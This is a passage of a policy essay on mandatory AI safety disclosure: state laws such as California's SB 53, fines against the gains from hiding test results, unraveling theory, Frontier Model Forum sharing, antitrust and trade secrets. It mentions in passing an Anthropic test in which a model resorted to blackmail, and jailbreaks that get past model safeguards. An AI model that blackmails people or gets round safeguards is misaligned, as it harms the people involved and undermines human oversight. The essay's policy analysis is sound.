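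The payoffs above also leave out the water company, which could protect itself if it knew about the danger. If *c* is 3 and both developers disclose, they lose a combined 2, but the rule is still worthwhile if it saves water companies and everyone else more than 2. This benefit to others justifies a mandate better than the developers' own gains do. As Askell and colleagues note, companies in a price war also face a collective action problem, but nobody wants the law to solve it for them, because their customers benefit from low prices.

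*Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) studied a similar problem in financial markets. Information about one company often helps investors value another. For example, investors can price a new company's shares more accurately if similar companies have published detailed accounts. The company that publishes bears the cost, but other companies get part of the benefit. "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else," Pfleiderer said in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Corporate Disclosure*.

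In their mathematical model, greater precision in disclosure costs more, and each company chooses the level that is best for itself given what the others do. The result is often inefficient for society because the companies ignore the benefits to others. This supports the case for regulation whether or not customers punish a company that discloses, since companies would publish too little even if *r* were zero.

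But Admati and Pfleiderer also found that requiring a minimum level of precision only sometimes helps. The right amount of disclosure depends on a company's costs and on how closely its value is tied to other companies' values, and a small change in either can greatly change that amount. They thought that one rule for all industries or countries was unlikely to work and might be worse than no regulation.

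The two-company example, though much simpler than their model, can show how this might happen. Suppose disclosure costs A 1 and B 6, because B is small and has no staff for the work. Under a uniform rule, A gains 1 and B loses 4, so together they lose 3. With no rule, they would lose nothing. If the public gains less than 3, the rule does more harm than good.

Exempting B would spare it high costs, but B could then stay silent and take business from A, which would restore the competitive penalty. SB 53 compromises by requiring only basic facts in the transparency reports of developers below the $500 million revenue threshold. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the bill for distinguishing between large and small companies, saying that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or be accused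 of it. The lighter duty restores little of the penalty if small developers compete with large ones for few of the same customers. A company that sells a comparable model but isn't covered by the law at all is a bigger problem.

### The fines are small compared with the gain from hiding

California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own framework. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

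If the state catches one violation in four, the expected fine is at most $250,000. On financial grounds alone, a developer should then comply only if *r* + *c* is below $250,000. Anthropic's revenue, reported in July at $65 billion a year, amounts to $1 million about every eight minutes.

The gain from hiding a bad test result is the profit on business that would otherwise move elsewhere, not the company's total revenue. Nobody has measured this gain, but even a small one would outweigh the fine. Suppose disclosing a bad result would cost a company of Anthropic's size 0.1 percent of its annual sales, and that its profit margin is 20 percent. It would lose $13 million in profit. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $52 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice, even before counting the cost of preparing the report.

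For a developer with revenue of just over $500 million, the same assumptions give a loss of $100,000, and a fine of a little over $400,000 would be enough to deter hiding. California's maximum could therefore deter the smallest of the large developers while barely affecting the biggest. A fixed dollar cap has this weakness whenever the gain from hiding grows with a company's revenue.

Legislators had considered larger fines. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, ten times the amended limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the $30 million maximum would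 have been less than $52 million.

From January 2027, a company that withholds the same information in California, New York and Illinois could face a penalty in each state. SB 53 also caps the fine for each violation but doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat one missing report as several. Even so, a developer would need to expect dozens of maximum fines for the total to approach $52 million.

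The maximum European fine, 3 percent of turnover, would be about $2 billion for a company with a turnover of $65 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine is almost $490 million, far more than the $13 million in the example. Because the fine rises with turnover, it also remains significant as companies grow. At the same odds of detection, a company facing the maximum fine should comply whenever disclosure would cost it less than 0.75 percent of its turnover.

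The chance of detection also varies greatly between duties. Anyone can see that a developer has released a model without a transparency report, so *p* for a missing report is close to one, provided the Attorney General is willing to sue. An omitted test result or an unreported incident is much harder to discover. Companies are therefore likely to publish the required documents but to be less reliable about what they put in them.

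Confidential reports should be easier to obtain in one respect. If customers never see a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, the company that files it loses no business to rivals that don't report. Then *r* is close to zero, and the expected fine only has to exceed *c*. But the company may still worry about leaks or about what investigators will do with the report.

### What else could make companies comply

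Companies may obey a law even when the fine alone is too small to make obedience profitable. Large developers sell to banks, hospitals and governments, some of which may avoid a supplier that breaks safety laws. If a company loses a $50 million contract because of a lawsuit, that loss will matter to it much more than the fine. In the model, any such loss adds to *F*, although, like the fine, it depends on somebody discovering the violation.

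Reputation cannot fully replace fines. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that companies in an industry share part of their reputation, so those that take fewer precautions benefit from their competitors' higher standards. If most developers report carefully, customers may come to trust AI companies in general, including one that hides its test results. A public finding that a named company broke the law would help customers distinguish it from the others.

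Customers also have to be able to act on what they learn. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' risk disclosures, argues more broadly that disclosure leads to accountability only if the people who receive it can impose consequences. A hospital that has built its records system around one developer's model may keep paying for it after reading a damning report, because switching would take a year.

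Whistleblowers make violations more likely to be detected. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting violations of the law to the Attorney General or federal authorities, or use contracts that would prevent such reports. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

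In the original example, raising the chance of detection from one in four to one in two would halve the necessary fine, from 16 to 8. Protecting employees who report violations could enforce the law more cheaply than hiring more investigators, since employees already know which results the company left out. But SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job includes the relevant risks, and the legislature removed contractors from it before passing the bill. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists employee protections as a feature of SB 53 but not of New York's law.

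Record-keeping may also help expose violations. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing a secret. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator who doubts the explanation could check it later, so the company can't safely assume that a redacted finding will remain secret.

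SB 53's ban on false statements makes it riskier to use reassuring language to conceal a danger. A developer can leave some awkward details out of a summary, but it breaks the law if it claims to have found no catastrophic risk when its tests showed one. The fine for a false statement has the same $1 million limit, so the ban adds little to the expected fine under SB 53. It could matter more in combination with other laws, because SB 53 does not replace existing legal duties and a misleading report might also lead to a consumer-protection suit with much larger penalties. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects companies that were honestly wrong, but a dishonest company can also invoke it in court.

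The people who run a company may also want to tell the truth. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to analyse a worst case, but they find the assumption implausible. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can encourage them to behave that way. Anthropic published the result of its blackmail test four months before the legislature passed SB 53, when no California law required it to. A company that followed the payoffs in the example would have withheld the result, so Anthropic either expected a smaller loss than the one in the example or had reasons to publish that the example leaves out.

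## The case that companies will share without being made to

Anthropic may have had commercial reasons for publishing its blackmail result. If customers take silence as a sign of bad news, a company with a fairly good record loses business by keeping quiet. Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that every company except the most dangerous will disclose voluntarily and that a mandate would add little. Supporters of voluntary sharing can also point to an industry body through which leading developers exchange findings in confidence.

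### How silence becomes bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed how competition for buyers can lead sellers to disclose information they would rather keep private. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose developers A, B and C have each tested how much their models help with cyberattacks, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 100. A's model scores 20, B's 50 and C's 80. Customers know the three scores but not which company has which. If no company discloses its score, customers expect each model to score 50, the average.

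A publishes its score because doing so makes it look 30 points safer. Customers now know that the two silent companies scored 50 and 80, but not which is which, so they raise their estimate for each to 65. B had no reason to publish while customers assumed it was average, but it now looks 15 points more dangerous than it is, so it publishes too. Customers can then work out that C scored 80, even though C hasn't published its score.

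With a hundred companies the process would take longer but end the same way, because the safest company still silent can always do better by disclosing. This doesn't require goodwill, but it does require that companies can't lie, since otherwise C could claim a 20. Grossman and Milgrom both assumed that sellers can withhold the truth but can't misstate it. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk makes that assumption more realistic.

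### Why the process can stop early

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), asked what happens when disclosure is costly, for example because competitors can use the information. Suppose publishing costs each developer the equivalent of 20 points. A still benefits from publishing, because it gains 30. B would gain only 15, so it doesn't publish, and the process stops. Customers continue to rate both B and C at 65, which is 15 points too low for B and 15 points too high for C, the most dangerous of the three.

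Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dealt with buyers who may not know whether a silent company has anything to disclose, an obstacle that arises even if disclosure is free. Suppose three more developers have never run the test, and their models would score 50 on average. After A and B publish, C and these three stay silent. Customers can't tell the four apart, so they assign each the group's average of 57.5, which makes C look 22.5 points safer than it is.

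The two obstacles also reinforce each other. When the silent group includes the untested companies, B gains only 6 points by publishing after A, so any cost above 6 keeps it quiet. Without them, the cost would have to exceed 15.

| Assumptions | Who publishes | Score customers assign to silent companies | How much safer C looks than it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free; every company has tested | A and B | 80 | 0 |
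| Publishing costs 20 points; every company has tested | A | 65 | 15 |
| Publishing is free; three other companies have not tested | A and B | 57.5 | 22.5 |
| Publishing costs 20 points; three other companies have not tested | A | 56 | 24 |

Verrecchia's obstacle is larger for some kinds of safety information than for others. Publishing a safety framework does a company little harm, so companies can be expected to do it voluntarily, as the major developers did before any state required it. Publishing a detailed test result does much more harm, because it helps rivals and litigants. Unraveling should therefore work fairly well for frameworks but badly for specific dangers like the one to the water company.

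Dye's obstacle is smaller for routine tests than for incidents. Large developers state in their frameworks that they test for hacking ability, so customers can ask why a result is missing. But customers could infer nothing from Google's silence about its model's intrusions in the summer of 2026 while they didn't know that anything had happened. SB 53 requires these frameworks, so it may make voluntary disclosure work better by helping customers notice missing results.

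Buyers also have to treat silence as a bad sign. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player knew a number and could reveal or withhold it, and a second player guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and so tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. Yet when the second player received no number, they still guessed too high on average. A hospital buyer who finds no report about a model and assumes it is safe makes the same mistake.

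Even a careful buyer would struggle to rank real models as neatly as A, B and C, because developers choose their own tests. A developer with a bad result on cyberattacks can publish a good result on something else.

Finally, unraveling leads companies to disclose only what buyers care about. A bank that wants a coding assistant may not care whether the same model could help a stranger attack a water company. If it doesn't, a good score on a test for that risk wins A no business from the bank, and A has no commercial reason to publish it.

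### What developers exchange in confidence

Private exchange between developers avoids several of these problems because it doesn't depend on how customers react. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

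The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Flaws in models**, such as jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats to models**, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them or tamper with them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or an ability to act without supervision.

The developer in the earlier example could share its finding about the water company as a capability of concern. Other members could then check their own models. The agreement lets them use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents, so they couldn't use the finding to win over the developer's customers. The developer should therefore lose much less business by sharing this way than by publishing.

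The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and mutual, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after an event that meets a legal definition. Many near misses and early warnings don't meet such a definition, and the Forum thinks voluntary channels are better suited to them. It also warns that companies will tell each other less about problems if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report them.

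The Forum can fill a gap in the state laws, which don't require a developer to warn its rivals about a shared flaw. A law also has to define in advance what companies must report, but engineers who trust each other can discuss something no legislator foresaw.

But the Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive disadvantage. Those fears are strongest when a finding is embarrassing, so a voluntary channel probably works best for problems that don't reflect badly on any one company. The Forum's members also have an interest in keeping reporting laws narrow, because those laws apply to them.

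About a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and it planned to invite other frontier developers to join. The update says the exchanges made members' models safer, but it doesn't say how many exchanges there were or describe a flaw that a member fixed as a result. An earlier review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, said the details of how members used the agreement were unclear. It found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shares incident data with other companies.

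OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that train cheap imitations on the output of American models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. The copying may be dangerous, because an imitation can lack the original's safeguards. But it also costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit by US officials' estimates, so a company that warns its rivals about it also protects its own revenue. The episode shows that sharing through the Forum works when members face a common commercial threat, which is an easier case than a member reporting a danger in its own product.

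A joint exercise in 2025 came closer to that harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. Each company accepted that a rival would look for faults in its products. But they tested only models that were already public, so neither had to reveal what it knew about an unreleased one.

Other groups are planning similar arrangements. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia, announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange for information about threats from AI agents, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

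### How companies have acted on earlier promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks with each other and with governments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 signatories had kept their promises. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

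The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. Four indicators concerned information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Takes part in a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Takes part in a forum or mechanism that shares information on risks | 7 |
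| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the easiest indicator by joining a consortium at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on government, through agreements that let the Institute examine their models. But every company reported what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and companies evidently need little encouragement to publish information that helps them sell.

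These scores understate sharing that companies kept private. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reports, so a company could regularly share information with a rival and still score zero if it never said so publicly. The evidence also ends three months before the Forum's agreement. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders struggle to check whether companies kept their promises than that companies broke them.

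Forum members averaged 74 percent across all 30 indicators, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. Membership may have encouraged openness, but companies that were already more open may also have been more eager to join. Membership also helped companies meet the indicator on sharing information about risks.

Companies' written promises to share information are mostly weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including one on sharing information with other companies and governments. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent on that criterion because they made firm promises that specified what they would share and with whom. Amazon scored 75 percent and Google DeepMind 50 percent, but seven of the 12 scored 25 percent or less.

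OpenAI scored only 10 percent, although it had come first in the White House study. Its framework mentions working with government and industry but doesn't specify what it would share. OpenAI evidently shares more than its framework promises, so it could share less without breaking a written promise.

Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, the wording had become "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's score for information sharing partly for this reason. They note that a weaker document doesn't prove weaker practice, but outsiders have little other evidence of what a company does.

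The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, which cover how a company builds its model, what the model can do, what risks it poses and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The drop probably overstates any decline in openness, because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies they hadn't scored before.

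The five Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one. If unraveling were working on these questions, each company's silence would hurt it more as others answered, and scores should rise over time. But many of the indicators cover training data and computing power. Those details are valuable to competitors and reveal little about danger, so low scores on them fit Verrecchia's account of costly disclosure but are weak evidence about whether companies hide dangerous test results.

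### How antitrust law may discourage sharing

Some companies say they would share more if they were sure it was legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without looking into their effects. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

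In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applies these rules to AI developers and concludes that they could probably exchange incident reports or test each other's models lawfully. The legal risk grows if they also share commercial details such as prices or release dates, which could help them coordinate. An agreement that all developers will pause work when one company's model fails a safety test is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a limit on output.

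Even a lawful exchange can lead to an expensive lawsuit. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and a successful private plaintiff can normally recover three times its losses. Felstead thinks uncertainty about antitrust liability deters useful cooperation. He cites Anthropic's 2024 request for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are legal. Anonymous sources in the Hindustan Times story on model copying also said that antitrust uncertainty was limiting what the companies shared. However, companies that want legal protection have a reason to emphasise the problem, and the Forum has managed to exchange jailbreaks under existing law.

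A recent lawsuit fits Felstead's distinction between sharing information and limiting output. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Such an alleged slowdown differs from warning a rival about a jailbreak.

Congress could remove the uncertainty with a narrow exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI, which would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". Under the draft, the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Without that safeguard,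 companies could discuss prices or release dates at a meeting they called a safety briefing.

Felstead also considers extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research. Under that law, courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses. The law already seems to cover joint safety tests, but it applies only to companies with a contract and excludes agreements to limit output.

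Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be quicker than legislation. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they could issue new ones with a section on AI safety. Private parties could still sue, though, and a later administration could withdraw the guidance.

The same weakness affects the voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. In it, the companies agree to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this provision might serve as the narrow antitrust waiver Dario Amodei had requested. It may reassure companies that the current administration won't prosecute them for meeting, but a voluntary accord is unlikely to stop a private lawsuit.

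An exemption would allow companies to share but wouldn't require them to. In the payoff example, it would reduce the legal part of *c*, but a company could still learn from its rivals while revealing nothing. An exchange could expel members that don't contribute, but the other members would first have to notice that one was withholding information. The threat of expulsion also might not deter a company that already knows more than its rivals.

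A mandate could cover such a company and developers that never joined. It would also settle the antitrust question for whatever it required. Felstead points out that developers wouldn't violate antitrust law by pausing work if a statute required it, and the same reasoning should apply to a statute that required them to warn each other about shared flaws. An antitrust exemption would still be useful for cooperation that is hard to write into a statute, such as letting a rival's engineers test an unreleased model.

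## The case that mandates cost more than they yield

A mandate can bind a developer that would never join a voluntary exchange, but it also creates work for every company it covers. Opponents argue that this work burdens small companies most, that forced publication reveals a company's secrets to its rivals, and that the US Constitution limits what a state can make a company say. Some add that a duty to report discourages companies from testing at all.

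### Compliance costs for small companies

In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that disclosure mandates burden small companies more than large ones. He writes that companies face penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures, so they must spend heavily to avoid mistakes. A large company can give the work to lawyers and policy staff it already employs. A startup may not have even one lawyer, so the work falls to people who would otherwise build or sell the product. Perault expects this to concentrate the market among the largest platforms. Andreessen Horowitz funds AI startups and would profit if they spent less on compliance, but his reasoning about the costs is sound.

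Suppose compliance costs every company $2 million a year. That would be 20 percent of revenue for a startup earning $10 million, 0.4 percent for a developer earning $500 million, and about 0.003 percent for one earning $65 billion. Perault gives no estimate of the real cost, which depends on whether a law covers the startup and what it has to publish if so.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue below $500 million to publish basic facts about a new model, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Perault proposes a similar fact sheet as an alternative to heavier mandates. It would list a model's release date, supported languages, training data cutoff date and scores on standard benchmarks, along with the location of the company's headquarters and links to its terms of service. His objection therefore has little force against California's publication rules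 for smaller developers. But his fact sheet would be a poor substitute for the rules on large ones, because a developer could complete it without disclosing that its model can help someone break into a water company.

Perault also warns that startups could face fifty different sets of state rules. So far, the three state laws on frontier AI are similar enough that a company can meet all three deadlines for reporting incidents by following the strictest, though it must still file with three offices.

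Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offer another answer in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for Governor Newsom's expert group. They point out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so sharing it costs considerably less than creating it would. They also suggest that governments cut the cost further by building a good reporting interface and avoiding duplicate reports. This answer is good for OpenAI or Google, which wrote safety frameworks before any state required them, but weaker for a company that has never written one. Even at a large developer, lawyers have to check internal test notes before the company publishes them under threat of a fine.

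*AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, an essay by the law professor Martin Ebers, criticises the version of New York's RAISE bill that legislators passed in June 2025. Ebers wrote it for the Disruptive Competition Project, the policy site of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. He objected that the bill placed every duty on developers and none on the companies that modify models or build products with them, although those companies are often better placed to judge the risks of a particular use. He argued that developers can't measure the risk of "critical harm" before release, when most uses are still speculative, and that the bill gave no criteria for adequate safeguards. He also opposed mandatory audits, because outside auditors would find misuse just as hard to foresee.

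Much of this criticism no longer applies to New York, whose amended law dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and relies mainly on published documents and incident reports. The objection to audits now applies to Illinois, but if METR is right that the auditor there only checks a developer's compliance with the framework rules, the auditor won't have to foresee anything. Ebers's point about other companies is harder to answer, since a business that strips the safeguards from someone else's model and sells the result may have no obligations under the state laws. He would still require developers to give businesses that use their models enough information to add their own safeguards.

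The association's members would have to pay for compliance, which gives them a reason to publish such criticism. Their opposition is also weak evidence against Perault's argument, because the largest platforms would have a reason to welcome mandates that mainly helped them. It doesn't refute him, since a large company may oppose a rule that raises its own costs even if the rule costs its smaller rivals more.

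### What rivals learn from forced disclosure

In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company told the court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The economic worry is that if a law lets rivals copy a company's better method, the company gains less from it and so invests less in the next one. Economists have looked for this effect among gas companies in Pennsylvania and across many industries in Europe.

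Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Viewing?*, studied fracking in Pennsylvania. Gas companies pump water, sand and chemicals into shale, and the choice of chemicals affects how much gas comes out. From February 2011, the state required companies to report the chemicals they used in each well, but the reports were hard for rivals to get. Officials sometimes took 18 months or more to put them online, and reading the paper copies meant booking an appointment weeks ahead. From April 2012, companies had to post the information on a public website, although they could withhold chemicals they considered confidential. Because the state held the earlier reports, the researchers could see which chemicals companies had used before rivals had easy access to that information.

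One study compared the chemical recipes of 4,862 wells in pairs, scoring each pair's similarity from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (identical). Two wells drilled by different companies scored about 0.19 lower than two drilled by the same company. When the later company could see the earlier recipe, the gap shrank by about 0.013, or 7 percent.

That is a small change, but copying the right company seems to have been valuable. Wells yielded more gas when their recipes resembled those of productive rivals, but only if the rivals' recipes were already public. For one company in the state's northeast, the researchers' model predicts 403 thousand cubic feet of gas per foot of well in the first six months if the resemblance is fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 520 thousand if it is fairly high (the 75th), a difference of 29 percent. The researchers don't claim to have proved that disclosure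 caused the difference.

Companies also experimented less. A recipe counted as experimental if it fell outside every cluster of similar recipes among the previous 1,000 wells. The share of wells with experimental recipes dropped from 6.6 percent before public disclosure to 3.8 percent after. Among the most productive quarter of companies, whose experiments rivals copied most, the share dropped from 10.3 to 3.5 percent.

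These numbers support xAI's side of the argument, but less firmly than they seem. The earlier figure for the top companies rests on only 11 experimental wells over seven months. Fear of copying also can't easily explain why the least productive companies cut their experiments from 7.4 percent of wells to 1 percent, since no rival copied them before or after the rule. Companies may have needed fewer trials as they learned which recipes worked. Fetter and colleagues also cite separate work by Fetter, which found that such laws led companies to use fewer toxic chemicals, a public benefit to weigh against any lost invention.

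A fracking recipe is part of a production method, and rivals could see it alongside a record of how much gas it produced. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule requiring developers to publish how they train a model or build a safeguard, with evidence of how well it works. None of the state safety laws goes that far. If lawmakers did require developers to publish their safeguards in usable detail, the Pennsylvania results suggest that good safeguards would spread faster but that the leading companies might invent fewer of them.

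Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, studied financial accounts, which reveal much less about methods. The European Union requires limited-liability companies to publish accounts, but each country can let smaller ones publish only a short balance sheet, and the size limit varies by country. An industry full of mid-sized companies may therefore have to report in one country and be largely exempt in another. The researchers used this variation to compare industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. They measured innovation mainly with a survey in which companies confidentially tell statistical offices about their new products and processes. They applied each country's thresholds to the same Europe-wide distribution of company sizes so that national differences in size wouldn't distort the results.

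Where an extra 10 percent of companies in an industry had to report, the share of companies that innovated was lower by about 5 percent of its average. Total spending on innovation did not fall, because larger companies spent more while smaller ones spent less. The researchers' explanation is that larger competitors learn from the accounts which niches are profitable. They also studied Germany, which began to enforce its reporting rules seriously only in 2007. Total innovation spending in local markets did fall there, mostly in niches with only one or two companies.

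The European result is better evidence for Perault's worry about small companies than anything in his essay, but it only partly applies to AI. Europe's largest companies always had to report, so the rules differed mainly in what smaller ones had to report. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might explain the shift towards large companies. The American AI laws instead put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, and they don't require anyone to publish profits. The European result would become more relevant if a state extended its full duties to small developers.

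### Publishing what rivals know and redacting the rest

Bommasani and colleagues think lawmakers can avoid much of this conflict. They argue that a developer can publish what its competitors already know with little or no harm to its competitive position, and can give more sensitive information to the government if officials keep it secure. In their view, the AI industry is so immature that companies can still become more open without giving up much else of value.

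Some safety information fits this description well. Researchers have shown that a jailbreak for one model often works on others, so a developer loses little by disclosing that its model shares this weakness. But a company can't be sure what its rivals know, and it has a reason to underestimate their knowledge when a regulator asks. The findings outsiders most need may also be the ones that are new to everyone. If no other developer has tested its model on a water company's control software, the finding in the example is new to rivals as well as the public, and the principle gives no reason to expect that publishing it would do the developer little competitive harm.

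SB 53 deals with such cases by letting a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must explain what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text. The developer in the example could therefore publish that its model helps moderately skilled people attack industrial control software, but leave out the commands that worked and the design of the filter that now blocks them.

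Redaction answers the objection about trade secrets almost completely, but it makes the law easier to evade. The developer decides what counts as a secret, and no official reviews that decision before publication. A company could remove an embarrassing failure rate by claiming that the number would help its rivals. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents, which may make companies more careful about what they remove.

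### Making rivals pay for what they use

Redaction protects a company's secrets but prevents other companies from benefiting from them. Chemical regulators have long let rivals rely on a company's safety studies if they pay. Proving that a chemical is safe can take years of expensive tests, and repeating them wastes money and laboratory animals.

In the United States, a company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling it, and support the application with safety studies. A second company that wants to sell the same chemical can cite the first company's studies if it follows the payment rules in the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, which covers chemicals more generally, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it. A newcomer must first ask the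 European Chemicals Agency whether someone else has already registered the substance. If so, the newcomer must request any existing tests on vertebrate animals and may not repeat them.

| | US pesticide law | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays whom | A later applicant pays the company whose studies it cites | A later registrant pays the companies that funded the studies it needs |
| Period of protection | For a new active ingredient, the later applicant needs permission for 10 years after registration; otherwise it owes payment until a study is 15 years old | Payment until 12 years after a company submitted the study |
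| Amount | The companies negotiate; the statute has no formula | A fair, transparent and non-discriminatory share of the cost |
| If talks fail | After 90 days, either company can demand binding arbitration, which courts can overturn only for fraud or similar misconduct | The agency can let the newcomer use the studies once it has paid a share; the earlier company can sue in a national court for an equal share |
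| If a company refuses to take part | The later applicant loses its registration; the earlier company loses its right to payment | The newcomer gets no permission without proof of payment; an uncooperative earlier company can't block access |

Suppose a study cost the first European company €3 million. Under an equal split, a second company that needs the study pays the first €1.5 million. When a third joins, everyone's share falls to €1 million, so the third company pays €500,000 to each of the others.

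Monsanto challenged the American scheme in the Supreme Court. It had spent more than $23 million on its studies and argued that the government was taking its property by letting rivals use them and the public read them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for what it takes. Whether there was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each study. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing or using studies from that period could be a taking. The Court found no taking of later studies, because Monsanto knew that others could use them for a fee and submitted them anyway to sell its products. Even for the 1972–1978 studies, Monsanto could only seek compensation and could not stop the scheme.

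Unlike a simple mandate, such payment would partly compensate a developer that does far more safety research than its rivals.

But the chemical schemes depend on approval before sale, which American law doesn't require for AI models. A pesticide maker's application lists the studies it relies on, so everyone can see whose data it used. If an AI developer fixes a flaw that another developer has reported, outsiders can't tell whether it learned of the flaw from the report or found it independently.

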